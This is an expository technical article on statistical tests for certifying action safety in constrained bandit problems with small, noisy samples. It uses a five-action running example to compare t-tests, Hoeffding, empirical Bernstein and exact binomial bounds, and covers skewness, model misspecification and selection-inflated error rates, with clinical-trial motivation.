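# Statistical safety tests for choosing actions in bandit problems with little, noisy data

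## The problem: earning reward while staying above a safety threshold

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the result of the action it takes. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a gambler can only find out by playing. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version with K actions and T rounds. In each round the learner picks an action and collects a reward from a distribution that depends only on the action and stays the same throughout. The learner aims to maximize its total reward over the T rounds. If it always plays the action that has done best so far, it learns nothing about the others, so it has to use some rounds to explore.

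An action that earns reward can also cause harm, as when a drug relieves a symptom but has serious side effects. Researchers therefore study bandits with a second measured result, the safety outcome, whose mean must reach a threshold. In one approach, the learner starts with a trusted default action and may play another action only after that action passes a statistical test for meeting the threshold. The test has a nominal error rate, such as 5%, but the usual justification for that rate assumes plenty of data collected without regard to earlier results. A bandit learner may have little data and may choose its actions based on earlier results.

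### Treatment choice as a bandit

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner observes a context before choosing each action. For example, the context may be a patient's blood pressure, laboratory results and medical history, and the action a drug or dose. The learner then observes how far the patient improves (the reward) and how well the patient tolerates the treatment (the safety outcome), and repeats the process with the next patient. Because one drug may suit some patients and harm others, the learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each context. *Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior*, a trial protocol, applies this process to exercise. The algorithm uses a person's features and past results to recommend an option, then learns from the response.

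The study of bandit problems also began in medicine. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, trace the oldest bandit algorithm to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials with two treatments. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, a statistician who took up bandits around 1971 recalls thinking it unethical to keep randomising patients to therapies that were already doing poorly. Clinical researchers strongly disagreed. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, found that trialists had rarely used bandit designs. One major reason they gave was that steering patients towards the treatment that looks best can considerably reduce a trial's ability to detect a real difference between treatments. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, suggest that guaranteeing each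 patient's safety might help bring such designs into practice.

Early trials have few patients. *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* simulates a trial that enrols patients three at a time and stops at 36, of whom at most 24 receive the drug alone and 12 a combination. Its rule classifies a dose as unsafe when the estimated probability that the toxicity risk is 30% or more exceeds a preset limit. A learner in such a trial has to judge the safety of each dose from perhaps a dozen patients.

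### How bandit learners explore

Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions that each either succeed or fail. The learner has tried actions 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and action 3 only five times, with 2 successes. A greedy learner, which always plays the action with the best record, will keep playing action 1 and will probably never find out whether action 3 is better.

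An ε-greedy learner plays the greedy action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random. It returns to action 3, but it uses as many exploratory rounds on action 2, even though a thousand trials have almost ruled that action out.

Upper-confidence-bound algorithms (UCB) add a bonus to each action's average and play the action with the highest total. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gives the bonus as √(C/n), where n is the number of times that action has been played and C grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Action 3, with 5 plays, has a bonus about 14 times that of action 1, with 1,000 plays, so the learner tries action 3 until its bonus has shrunk. *A Contextual-bandit-based Approach for Informed Decision-making in Clinical Trials* (2018) explains that the bound of a neglected treatment rises during a trial until it overtakes the others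 and a new patient receives that treatment.

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate, draws one value from each distribution and plays the action with the highest draw. In the example, it picks action 1 about 82% of the time, action 3 about 18% of the time and action 2 almost never.

UCB and Thompson sampling are efficient because they seek out actions with uncertain results. But the side effects of an action with few trials are also poorly measured. Khezeli and Bitar point out that such unconstrained exploration may violate a safety requirement, even when it earns high reward.

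### A running example

Each action a has a mean safety outcome s(a), with higher values safer, and τ is the safety threshold. An action is safe if s(a) ≥ τ, and its safety margin is s(a) − τ. Papers that measure a cost or toxicity instead reverse the inequality. A violation is a round in which the learner plays an action whose true mean safety outcome is below τ. Regret is the reward the learner loses compared with always playing the best safe action.

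The example in the table has five actions, 200 rounds and no contexts. Each measurement of reward or safety has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. At the start, the learner knows that action A, the default, is safe, but knows nothing about the other four. The last three columns contain calculated values.

| Action | Safety margin s(a) − τ | Mean reward | Regret if played for all 200 rounds | Violations if played for all 200 rounds | Chance that a single safety outcome falls below τ |
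|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (default) | +0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31% |
| B | +0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 0 | 31% |
| C | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| D | −0.2 | 0.8 | −60 | 200 | 58% |
| E | −0.5 | 1.0 | −100 | 200 | 69% |

A learner that considers only reward will favor E, where every round is a violation. The best safe action is C, which is above the threshold by only a fifth of the standard deviation of one measurement. If the learner spread its 200 rounds evenly, each action would get 40 observations, and their average would have a standard error of about 0.16. C would then be only 1.3 standard errors above the threshold, and D would be 1.3 below it. The even split would also cause 80 violations, 40 each on D and E.

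Most of the difficulty comes from the pair C and D. *Prudent-Banker* (2026) proves a lower bound on what any algorithm can achieve in a related problem, where safety means doing no worse than a baseline. The proof uses two environments that differ only in whether one action is slightly better or slightly worse than the baseline. Playing that action often violates safety if it is worse, while playing it rarely sacrifices reward if it is better. No algorithm can avoid this tradeoff until it has enough data to distinguish the two environments.

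The best safe action is also sensitive to the true margins. If C's true margin were −0.01 instead of +0.2, the best safe action would be B, and the attainable reward would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 a round. *Safely Optimal* (Das, Azize and Basu) shows that exactly identifying the safely optimal policy from noisy reward and cost signals is statistically unstable, which is consistent with this example.

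The negative regrets in the table show that a learner scored on reward alone can gain by breaking the constraint. To prevent this, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, penalize each round by the larger of its shortfalls in reward and safety. In the running example, a round of E gets a penalty of 0.5, but so does a round of the default, and D (0.2) is penalized less than B (0.3). This leniency is intentional, because they consider a slightly excessive side effect a permissible risk for a few patients if it helps to find a good dose. Someone who disagrees has to count violations separately from regret, as Chen and colleagues also do.

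### What a safety test decides

A hypothesis test is a rule that uses data to decide whether to reject a claim, called the null hypothesis. In a safety test, the null hypothesis is that the action is unsafe, meaning s(a) < τ. The action passes if the test rejects this hypothesis.

The test can err by passing an unsafe action or by holding back a safe one. Its level, α, is the highest probability of passing an unsafe action, whatever that action's true mean; the worst case is an action just below the threshold. The test's power is the probability that it passes a safe action, which depends on how far the action's mean is above the threshold, how noisy the measurements are and how many there are. Once the designer picks α, these factors determine the power, which tends to be poor with little, noisy data. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* describes this difficulty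 in medicine. The standard randomised trial maximises power but gives many participants the inferior treatment, and in a rare disease those participants may be a substantial share of all patients.

α bounds the chance that an unsafe action passes, but the share of passed actions that are unsafe can be far higher. Suppose a learner tests 100 actions with α = 0.05. Of these, 80 are unsafe and right at the safety threshold, so each has a 5% chance of passing. The other 20 are safe, and the test passes each with 30% probability. On average, 4 unsafe and 6 safe actions pass, so 40% of the passed actions are unsafe even though the test works as designed.

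The null hypothesis is "unsafe" because a test with little data seldom rejects its null, so the null largely determines what the learner does early on. Suppose the learner has 10 observations of action D, which is unsafe, and knows the size of the noise. At α = 0.05, a test with the null "unsafe" passes D about 1% of the time. A test with the null "safe" would detect that D is unsafe only 16% of the time and leave it in use the other 84%. The drawback of the null "unsafe" is that the safe action C, by symmetry, has only a 16% chance of passing.

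Some researchers start from the opposite presumption, that an action is safe until the data show otherwise. In *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020), an algorithm called the Safety Inspector begins with all actions in play, 1,000 of them in one simulation, and discards those that the data show to be unsafe. It eventually finds every unsafe action, but only by playing them. That is reasonable when a violation does little harm, such as a failed request to a server, but a patient harmed in an early round doesn't benefit when the algorithm later identifies the treatment as unsafe.

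Safe policy improvement, a neighbouring field, also uses "unsafe" as the null hypothesis. In this field, an analyst has one fixed set of past data and must decide whether to replace a policy already in use. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts a new policy only when the analyst can certify, with high probability, that it beats the baseline. *SNPL* (2025) covers cases with several safety measures, or guardrails, and returns to the baseline if the lower bound on any of them falls below zero. Guarantees in this work are either finite-sample, holding at every sample size under the stated assumptions, or asymptotic, holding only in the limit of growing data. *CSPI-MT* (2024) uses asymptotic guarantees because the inequalities behind finite-sample ones are conservative and reduce power. Asymptotic guarantees may be unreliable with only a few dozen observations.

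### Why there has to be a default action

Before the first round there are no data, so no valid test can show that an action is safe, but the learner must still choose one. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary" in their setting, because the constraint applies from the first round. The safety of this action is not tested within the bandit problem but assumed from outside knowledge, usually long use. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) defends the assumption by arguing that most industrial settings already have a production system to fall back on. In medicine, the equivalent is the best treatment known to date.

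Some methods need no separate safe action. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) study doses on a continuous scale, and a dose of zero has no cost in their model. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues plays every action once at the start and accepts some violations, limiting them to a number that grows with the logarithm of T.

A learner that keeps choosing a default action stays safe but learns little. If A and C are unrelated drugs, two hundred rounds of A give no information about C. Khezeli and Bitar avoid this problem by assuming that actions are mixtures and that reward is linear in the mixture. Their learner blends a little of an untried action into the default, and it stays above the threshold as long as the default's reward exceeds the threshold by some margin, which they call an exploration budget. Separate drugs can't be blended this way, so testing C requires someone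 to take it before it has passed the safety test.

### Four promises that go by the name of safety

"Safe with high probability" can mean several things, and the differences are large.

Khezeli and Bitar guarantee that in each round, considered separately, the mean reward of the action played is at or above the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Applied to a safety outcome, the condition is P(s(a_t) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − α for every round t, where a_t is the action played in that round. This is the natural target for a test that the learner runs afresh each round at level α. With T = 200 and α = 0.05, it allows up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 expected violations per run. This bound holds however the rounds depend on each other, but the dependence affects how the violations are spread across runs. If the errors were independent, nearly every run would contain some violations, and the chance of a run with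 none would be about 1 in 28,000. At the other extreme, 95% of runs would have no violations and the remaining 5% would have one in every round. Bandit learners are probably closer to the second pattern, because the lucky data that made an unsafe action pass the test remain in the record and can make it pass again in the next round.

A stricter guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, no violation occurs in any of the T rounds. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) uses this guarantee, as do Pacchiano and colleagues in their main setting. Algorithms that maintain a set of plausible parameter values instead of running tests are usually designed to provide it. A crude way to obtain it from a per-round guarantee is to divide α evenly among the rounds, which here gives 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 per round. An action's estimate must then exceed the threshold by 3.5 standard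 errors instead of 1.6, though there are less conservative corrections for testing the data repeatedly. Even the whole-run guarantee does not limit the number of violations in the remaining 5% of runs. If every round in those runs were a violation, the expected number per run, averaged over all runs, would again be 10.

Conservative bandits constrain cumulative reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) requires the learner's total reward to stay above a fixed percentage of what the baseline would have earned, at every point in time. Reward earned in earlier rounds can therefore make up for poor actions later. Suppose the baseline earns 1 a round and the requirement is 90%. After 50 rounds of the baseline, the learner may play an action that earns nothing five times in a row and still meet the requirement. This is sensible for a company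 that cares about quarterly revenue, but it doesn't constrain a separate safety outcome. In the running example, a learner that played E in every round would easily meet the requirement.

A cumulative constraint also fails when it is applied to the safety outcome itself. If the average margin over the run only has to be zero or better, the best plan in the running example is to alternate C and D, which earns 0.65 a round, more than any safe action, but causes 100 violations. Chen and colleagues raise this objection for clinical trials, where alternating between ineffective placebos and effective but harmful doses helps nobody. They extend it to a relaxation, also studied by Pacchiano and colleagues, that constrains the expected safety outcome of a randomised choice in each round. The learner can satisfy this constraint while regularly drawing the harmful action. Averaging over people causes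 the same problem as averaging over time. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) gives the example of video uploads, where a limit on overall reliability could leave low-quality videos unaffected and make uploads of high-quality videos less reliable. It therefore compares the chosen action with the baseline action separately in each context.

All of these guarantees concern means. Dragazis and Pacchiano instead guarantee that the cost that actually occurs in a round stays at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. They do this because a dose with an acceptable average can still be catastrophic for one patient, especially where higher doses make the response less predictable. More data alone cannot provide this guarantee, since data reduce the uncertainty about the mean but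 not the scatter of individual outcomes. Dragazis and Pacchiano use separate error probabilities for the uncertainty and the scatter, and lower the dose to reduce the scatter.

The running example has no dose to lower. Its default action is safe by the definition used so far, yet 31% of its individual outcomes fall below the threshold. Reducing that share to 5% would require a margin of at least 1.64, but the widest margin among the five actions is 0.5.

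## Testing one action against the threshold

The simplest safety test uses n independent, identically distributed measurements of a single action's safety outcome. The designer fixes n in advance, and the choice of action does not depend on the data. From the measurements, the learner computes a lower confidence bound L, which exceeds the true mean s(a) with probability at most α. The action passes if L ≥ τ. An unsafe action has s(a) < τ, so it can pass only if L exceeds s(a), which happens with probability at most α.

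*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, presents a learning algorithm with this kind of guarantee. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability, and the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the minimum with at most that probability. Whether the guarantee holds with 20 or 50 observations depends on how the learner computes L. Most methods subtract a margin for uncertainty from the sample mean. The size of the margin depends on what the designer assumes about the outcomes.

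### The t-test and its power

Student's t-test uses

L = Ȳ − t · S/√n,

where Ȳ is the sample mean, S is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − α quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. At α = 0.05, t is 1.73 for 20 observations and 1.68 for 50. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, an action exactly at the threshold passes with probability α, however small n is. For other distributions the test relies on averages being approximately normal. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, cite n > 30 as a common rule for when this approximation is good enough, though they add that the adequate size depends on the setting.

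The running example has normal noise, so the t-test keeps its error rate there and the difficulty is power. If the learner knows the noise level σ, the number of observations that gives a safe action an 80% chance of passing at α = 0.05 is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · σ / safety margin)²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal quantiles for 95% and 80%. With σ = 1, action B (margin 0.5) needs about 25 observations and action C (margin 0.2) about 155. The t-test, which has to estimate σ, needs one or two more. Because n grows with the inverse square of the margin, an action with a margin of 0.1 would need about 620.

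If the learner splits its 200 rounds evenly, at 40 per action, B passes the test about 94% of the time, C 35% and the unsafe action D 0.2%. The test almost always excludes D, but it also usually excludes C, the best safe action. The learner would have to use 155 of its rounds on C to give it an 80% chance of passing.

These figures treat τ as known. Some applications instead define the threshold relative to the default action. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, for example, the decision maker sets the largest acceptable decrease in the safety outcome. The learner then has to estimate the default's mean as well, and the test must account for the uncertainty in both estimates. With equally many observations of C and the default, the test needs about 310 of each to reach 80% power at a margin of 0.2. A long record of the default removes the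 need for most of the extra observations.

### Bounds for outcomes with known limits

Some methods do without normality, but they need to know the limits within which outcomes can fall. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality. For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the probability that the sample mean exceeds the true mean by m or more is at most exp(−2nm²). Setting this equal to α and solving for m gives

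L = Ȳ − √(ln(1/α) / (2n)).

For outcomes between a and b, the deduction is multiplied by b − a. The guarantee holds for finite samples, even if the outcomes have different distributions. But for a given range, the deduction is the same whether the outcomes vary a lot or hardly at all.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, derived a bound that uses the observed variance:

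L = Ȳ − √(2S² ln(2/α) / n) − 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1)).

It also holds for any sample size of at least 2, as long as the outcomes are independent and between 0 and 1. Only the first of the two deductions depends on the standard deviation, and it shrinks as the standard deviation does.

The table gives the calculated deduction for each method when S = 0.2 and α = 0.05.

| Observations | t-test | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
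|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.274 | 0.574 |
| 50 | 0.047 | 0.173 | 0.252 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.026 |

With 50 observations, an action with a sample mean of 0.70 passes a threshold of 0.60 under the t-test but fails under Hoeffding's bound and the empirical Bernstein bound. If the true margin is 0.1 and the true standard deviation is 0.2, the t-test needs about 27 observations to reach 80% power, Hoeffding's bound needs about 194, and the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 183. The finite-sample guarantee therefore requires about seven times as much data.

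Hoeffding's deduction is large partly because it does not use the variance. It has to be valid for all outcomes between 0 and 1, which can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a normal-theory deduction would be 0.116 at n = 50. Hoeffding's is 0.173, and the remaining difference is there because the inequality holds for every such distribution and every n.

The bound designed to exploit a low variance gives the widest deduction at n = 50 because the variance has to be estimated from the same 50 observations. Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, which uses the true variance. With a known standard deviation of 0.2, the deduction would be only 0.089. They then replace the true standard deviation with an upper limit, the sample standard deviation plus √(2 ln(2/α)/(n − 1)). At n = 50 this adds 0.39, so a sample standard deviation of 0.2 gives an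 upper limit of 0.59, which is higher than the true standard deviation can be. Fifty observations are therefore too few to establish, at this level of certainty, that the variance is low. Allowing for this uncertainty widens the deduction mainly through the last term of the formula, which alone is 0.176, slightly more than Hoeffding's whole deduction.

This term shrinks like 1/n while Hoeffding's deduction shrinks like 1/√n, so the empirical Bernstein bound eventually becomes tighter, but only if S is below about 0.45. With S = 0.2, it is tighter from about 162 observations. For a learner with tens of observations per action, Hoeffding's bound is usually tighter, except where outcomes hardly vary.

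Tighter bounds are available. Anderson's bound, from 1969, uses the whole sample, not just its mean and variance. It puts a confidence band around the cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of outcomes at or below each value, and takes the worst mean of any distribution inside the band. Phan and colleagues note that Anderson's bound is never wider than Hoeffding's at the usual error rates, and is usually much tighter than Maurer and Pontil's. They also construct a family of bounds with the same guarantee, one of which is at least as tight as Anderson's on every possible sample. In their simulations with three distributions on [0, 1], another member of the family was substantially tighter still. The computation takes a few seconds for 50 observations, so the older formulas remain in use mainly because they are simple.

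A safety test that uses Anderson's method to compute the lower bound L requires the worst possible outcome but not the best. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, prove a related improvement to Hoeffding's lower bound. If the observations are independent and identically distributed, the largest observed outcome can replace the upper limit of the range. For example, if the largest of the 50 outcomes is 0.8, the deduction drops from 0.173 to 0.138 at the same confidence level.

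Learned-Miller and Thomas also propose a bound that is about as tight as the t-test's and that they conjecture is valid for all distributions on [0, 1]. They prove it is valid for outcomes with two possible values and found no violation in simulations with uniform, beta and yes/no distributions, using 10,000 samples for each setting. Two years later, Phan and colleagues still listed the general claim as unproven. The bound would be an attractive compromise for a safety test, but a designer who uses it is relying on a conjecture.

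None of this helps if the worst outcome has no known limit, as in the running example, where the noise is normal and therefore unbounded. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, point out that finite-sample bounds for unbounded data need some other advance knowledge, such as a limit on the variance or on how fast the tails fall off. The usual assumption is that the outcomes are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a stated σ. The deduction is then σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n), and with σ = 1 action C needs about 271 observations for 80% power instead of 155. The increase is moderate, but the learner has to know σ.

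### Counting harms

Many safety outcomes are yes/no: a patient has a serious side effect or doesn't. The threshold is then a limit p₀ on the harm rate, and the exact binomial test applies. If x of n patients were harmed, the action passes when

P(X ≤ x) ≤ α, where X is binomial with n trials and harm probability p₀.

The action passes if an action exactly at the harm limit would be unlikely to produce as few harms as were observed. The test assumes only that patients are independent and have the same probability of harm. Its corresponding confidence bound is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Phan and colleagues show that their own bound reduces to this one when outcomes can only be 0 or 1.

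The t-test can fail badly on such data. Suppose the limit is 5%, an action's true harm rate is 8%, and the learner has 20 observations. The learner sees no harm with probability 0.92²⁰ = 19%. All the outcomes are then identical, so the estimated standard deviation and the deduction are both zero, and the action passes with an estimated harm rate of 0%. If even one of the 20 observations is a harm, the test rejects the action, so the error rate for this action is 19%. For an action barely above the limit, the error rate is 0.95²⁰ = 36%, although the test's nominal error rate is 5%.

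A larger sample can raise the t-test's error rate, even well past the usual rule of 30 observations. At n = 53, the test passes an action only if there were no harms, and its error rate at the limit is 6.6%. At n = 54, it also passes an action with one harm, and the error rate jumps to 24%.

The exact test doesn't have this problem, but it needs many observations before it can pass an action. With no harms, the condition is 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which first holds at n = 59. With one harm, the learner needs 93 observations, and with two, it needs 124. After 20 harm-free patients, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is still 13.9%.

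| Test | Fewest harm-free observations needed to pass (limit 5%, α = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| t-test | 2 |
| Exact binomial | 59 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 174 |
| Hoeffding | 600 |

Here the empirical Bernstein bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's, because a sample without harms has zero variance. The exact test is much tighter than both, so there's little reason to use anything else for yes/no outcomes.

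Even so, the exact test often rejects good actions. An action with a harm rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, harms none of 59 patients only 55% of the time. From 59 to 92 observations, a single harm fails the action, so collecting more data lowers its chance of passing, to 40% at n = 92. The chance rises to 76% at n = 93 and first exceeds 80% at n = 124. A designer who fixes the sample size in advance should pick a size at which the chance of passing jumps, such as 59, 93 or 124.

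### Skewed outcomes and rare disasters

The yes/no example is an extreme case of a skewed distribution in which most outcomes are fine and a few are very bad. If a sample misses the bad outcomes, its mean is too high and its standard deviation is too low, so the t-test deducts too little from a mean that is already too high.

Phan and colleagues tested how much this matters for milder distributions on [0, 1]. They drew 10,000 samples at each sample size and computed upper bounds on the mean at α = 0.05. At small sample sizes, the t-test's error rate exceeded 5% for a beta(1,5) distribution, which has a long tail towards high values, and even for the uniform distribution, which has no skew. They report no such failure for a beta(5,1) distribution, which has a long tail towards low values. A safety test uses lower bounds, so the directions swap, and the t-test has trouble when the distribution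 has a long tail towards harm, as one would expect of most safety outcomes.

The standard first-order correction for skewness puts the actual error rate of a 5% t-test at roughly 5% plus 11% × skewness/√n when the long tail is on the harmful side. For the beta(1,5) distribution, which has a skewness of 1.18, this gives about 8% at n = 20 and 7% at n = 50, which many designers could accept. But the correction is unreliable for strongly skewed data. In the yes/no example, it gives an error rate of 15%, but the true rate is 36%. Phan and colleagues also mention a log-normal example in which the sample mean is still visibly skewed after 80 observations.

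Rare disasters are a worse problem. Suppose an action behaves like B in 98% of rounds, with a margin of 0.5 and normal noise of standard deviation 1, but its outcome is lower by 30 in the other 2%. Its mean margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so it is unsafe. About 60% of samples of 25 observations contain no disaster, and on those the t-test passes the action about as often as it passes B. Overall, the test passes this unsafe action nearly half the time, at a nominal 5%. No analysis of the same 25 observations could do much better, since most samples contain no disaster. Hoeffding's bound protects against this only because the designer has to state the possible range in advance. With a range of 40, the deduction after 200 observations is still 3.5, so B would not pass either.

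The bootstrap is a common alternative to the t-test. The learner draws many samples of size n from its data, with replacement, and computes the mean of each. In the simplest version, the 5th percentile of these means serves as L. Learned-Miller and Thomas describe bootstrap intervals as generally the tightest available, with error rates near α for many common distributions. These intervals have no finite-sample guarantee, even for normal data. A more refined version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, isn't defined when all observations are equal. The simplest version is defined in that case, but a sample with no harms produces only resamples with no harms, so the test passes the action, as the t-test does.

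### What comparisons of the tests have found

Several researchers have compared these methods in safe policy improvement, where the analyst works from a fixed set of past data. The most relevant comparison is in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021). Its method requires evidence that a new policy is at least as good as the baseline on each of several objectives, such as speed and safety. It estimates the policy's mean on each objective from the past data, lowers each estimate by a deduction and compares the result with the baseline's measured performance. To keep the total error rate at δ, it tests each of the d objectives at level δ/d.

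Satija and colleagues tried two deductions, one from the t-test and one from an extension of Maurer and Pontil's bound. The extension first caps large outcomes at a constant, which they set to 0.5. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the capped outcomes is also valid for the original ones. They found that the extended bound returned "very conservative" policies, and they used the t-test in all their experiments. They concede that the t-test's normality assumption is technically false and that the failure rate could in theory exceed δ, but they consider this unlikely in practice.

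The main experiment used 100 randomly generated mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, in which the learner has to reach the far corner while avoiding pits. It varied the quality of the baseline and the weights on the two objectives, for 12 combinations, and gave the learner 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 recorded runs. A new policy counted as a failure if it did worse than the baseline on either objective. With δ = 0.1, which allots 5% to each objective, the t-test version's average failure rate stayed below 10% at every amount of data.

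This is encouraging, but it's weak evidence that the t-test has the right error rate with ten observations. When no candidate policy passes, the learner returns the baseline, which never counts as a failure. The failure rate can therefore be low because the test is accurate, because it seldom passed any candidate, or because few candidates were unsafe. Telling these apart would require the share of unsafe candidates that passed. Satija and colleagues also give no figures for the empirical Bernstein version, so their comparison shows that it was too conservative to be useful to them, but not by how much.

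*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) cites earlier work in which bootstrap bounds made learning about ten times as data-efficient as bounds with finite-sample guarantees. That is close to the factor of seven in the calculation above, though the settings differ. In the earlier work, the analyst reweights old data to imitate a new policy. Reweighting can multiply single outcomes by large factors, which widens the range that a guaranteed bound must cover. It also makes the data more skewed, and Phan and colleagues warn that averages of such data can remain skewed at sample sizes well above 30. Reweighting therefore increases the data-efficiency advantage of methods without guarantees, but it also makes their approximations less reliable.

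Newer bounds have narrowed the gap, but mostly for larger samples. Chugg and Ramdas present a variance-adaptive bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, a stronger requirement than the one here. It is tighter than the best earlier formula of its kind once there are roughly 500 to 1,000 observations, and looser with fewer. Saux (2024), in *Mathematics of statistical sequential decision-making*, studies small samples, motivated by the follow-up of patients after weight-loss surgery. The thesis contrasts such health recommendations with online advertising, where data are plentiful and a single decision carries little risk. One of its new bounds, called empirical Chernoff, is meant for outcomes whose limits and variance are unknown. The bound instead requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which the thesis calls second-order sub-Gaussian.

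With tens of observations per action, the choice of test depends on the kind of outcome. The exact test suits yes/no outcomes. The t-test suits continuous outcomes without a long harmful tail, because its excess error is probably a few percentage points at most and the alternative test rarely passes any action. Where rare disasters are plausible, neither approach gives a usable answer from the data alone, so the designer has to rely on outside knowledge of how bad outcomes can get.

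### Testing in a given context

In a contextual problem, the learner tests an action for the patient at hand. The usual approach models the mean safety outcome of the action as x′β, a weighted sum of the features in x (including a constant), and estimates the weights β by linear regression on the n past patients who received the action. Let X be the table of their features, with n rows and d columns, and let σ̂ be the residual standard deviation, computed with n − d degrees of freedom. The action passes for a patient with features x if

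(x′β̂ − τ) / (σ̂ √(x′(X′X)⁻¹x)) ≥ t,

where β̂ is the estimate of β and t is the 1 − α quantile with n − d degrees of freedom. The denominator is the standard error of the predicted mean for this patient. With only a constant in x, it equals S/√n and the test is the ordinary t-test. The error rate is exactly α at the threshold if the linear model is correct and the noise is independent, normal and equally large for all patients.

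The standard error depends on how unusual the patient is. Suppose the only feature is blood pressure, and the learner has 40 observations with noise of standard deviation 1. For a patient with average blood pressure, the standard error is 0.16, the same as without features. For a patient two standard deviations from the average, it is 0.35. At a margin of 0.2, reaching 80% power takes about 155 observations for the first patient and 770 for the second.

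Adding features increases the standard error for all patients. Averaged over the patients in the data, the squared standard error is σ²d/n, so a model with ten weights needs about ten times as many observations as a simple average for the same precision. With 40 observations and ten weights, a learner has a typical standard error of 0.5, which is as large as the widest margin in the running example. The learner can reduce the standard error by leaving out features, but the test is then valid only if the smaller model is correct.

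A wrong model can do more damage than skewness, because the error doesn't disappear as data accumulate. Suppose a drug has a margin of −0.5 for elderly patients with kidney disease and +0.5 for all others. Each trait occurs independently in 20% of patients, so 4% have both. The learner's model has weights for age and kidney disease but no term for the combination. Fitted to unlimited data, it predicts a margin of +0.14 for that 4%, because the other 96% dominate the fit. The nominal 5% test passes the drug for these patients about 10% of the time with 50 observations, 17% with 200 and 65% with 2,000. With still more data, the rate approaches 100%.

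With few observations, the standard error is large enough to mask the model's mistake, so the test might appear to work tolerably well in a simulation at n = 50. Adding a term for the combination would correct the model, but the learner would then have to judge these patients almost entirely from their own results. For a drug that is safe for them with a margin of 0.5, it needs about 25 observations from this group. Since the group makes up 4% of all patients, getting that many means treating about 625 people. Testing every patient group separately therefore protects the small ones only if the learner can wait for their data.

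## Choosing an action and then testing it

A learner with several untried actions has to decide which one to test. The simplest rule is to pick the action with the highest estimated reward, test whether it is safe, and fall back on the default if it fails the test. Each round has four steps.

| Step | What it uses | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate | All past results | An estimated mean reward for every action |
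| 2. Propose | The estimated rewards | One candidate, the action with the highest estimate |
| 3. Test | The candidate's past safety outcomes, τ and α | Pass or fail |
| 4. Play | The test result | The candidate if it passed, otherwise the default, plus a new reward and safety outcome for the record |

In a contextual problem, the steps stay the same, but the estimates and the test apply to the current patient. This online procedure combines published parts, most of which come from research on choosing a policy from a fixed set of past data.

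In the running example, the rule almost always chooses the default action. With 40 observations of each action, the unsafe action E has the highest estimated reward about 81% of the time, and D, which is also unsafe, has the highest in nearly all other cases. Both almost always fail the test. More data makes the problem worse, because E earns the most and so has the highest estimate even more often.

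For C to have a chance of being chosen, the learner has to consider safety when it proposes an action. It could move on to the next-best action whenever a candidate fails, or it could propose only actions that look likely to pass. In both cases, it uses the same safety data to choose an action and to test it, so the test no longer has its nominal level.

### How selection inflates the error rate

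Suppose ten actions have true means just below the threshold, and the learner has separate data on each. Each action has about a 5% chance of passing a 5% test, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. A learner that tests the actions one by one until one passes will choose an unsafe action about 40% of the time. Testing only the action with the best safety record doesn't help. If the learner has the same number of observations of each action and knows the noise level, that action passes whenever any of the ten would.

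The action with the best record usually owes it partly to luck. With 40 observations per action and noise of standard deviation 1, the highest of the ten sample means is on average 0.24 above the true value, which is more than C's safety margin of 0.2.

Actions further below the threshold are less likely to pass by chance. If all ten have a margin of −0.2, the chance that at least one passes is about 2% with 40 observations per action and 11% with 10. But the designer doesn't know the margins in advance, so a guarantee has to cover the case in which many actions are just below the threshold.

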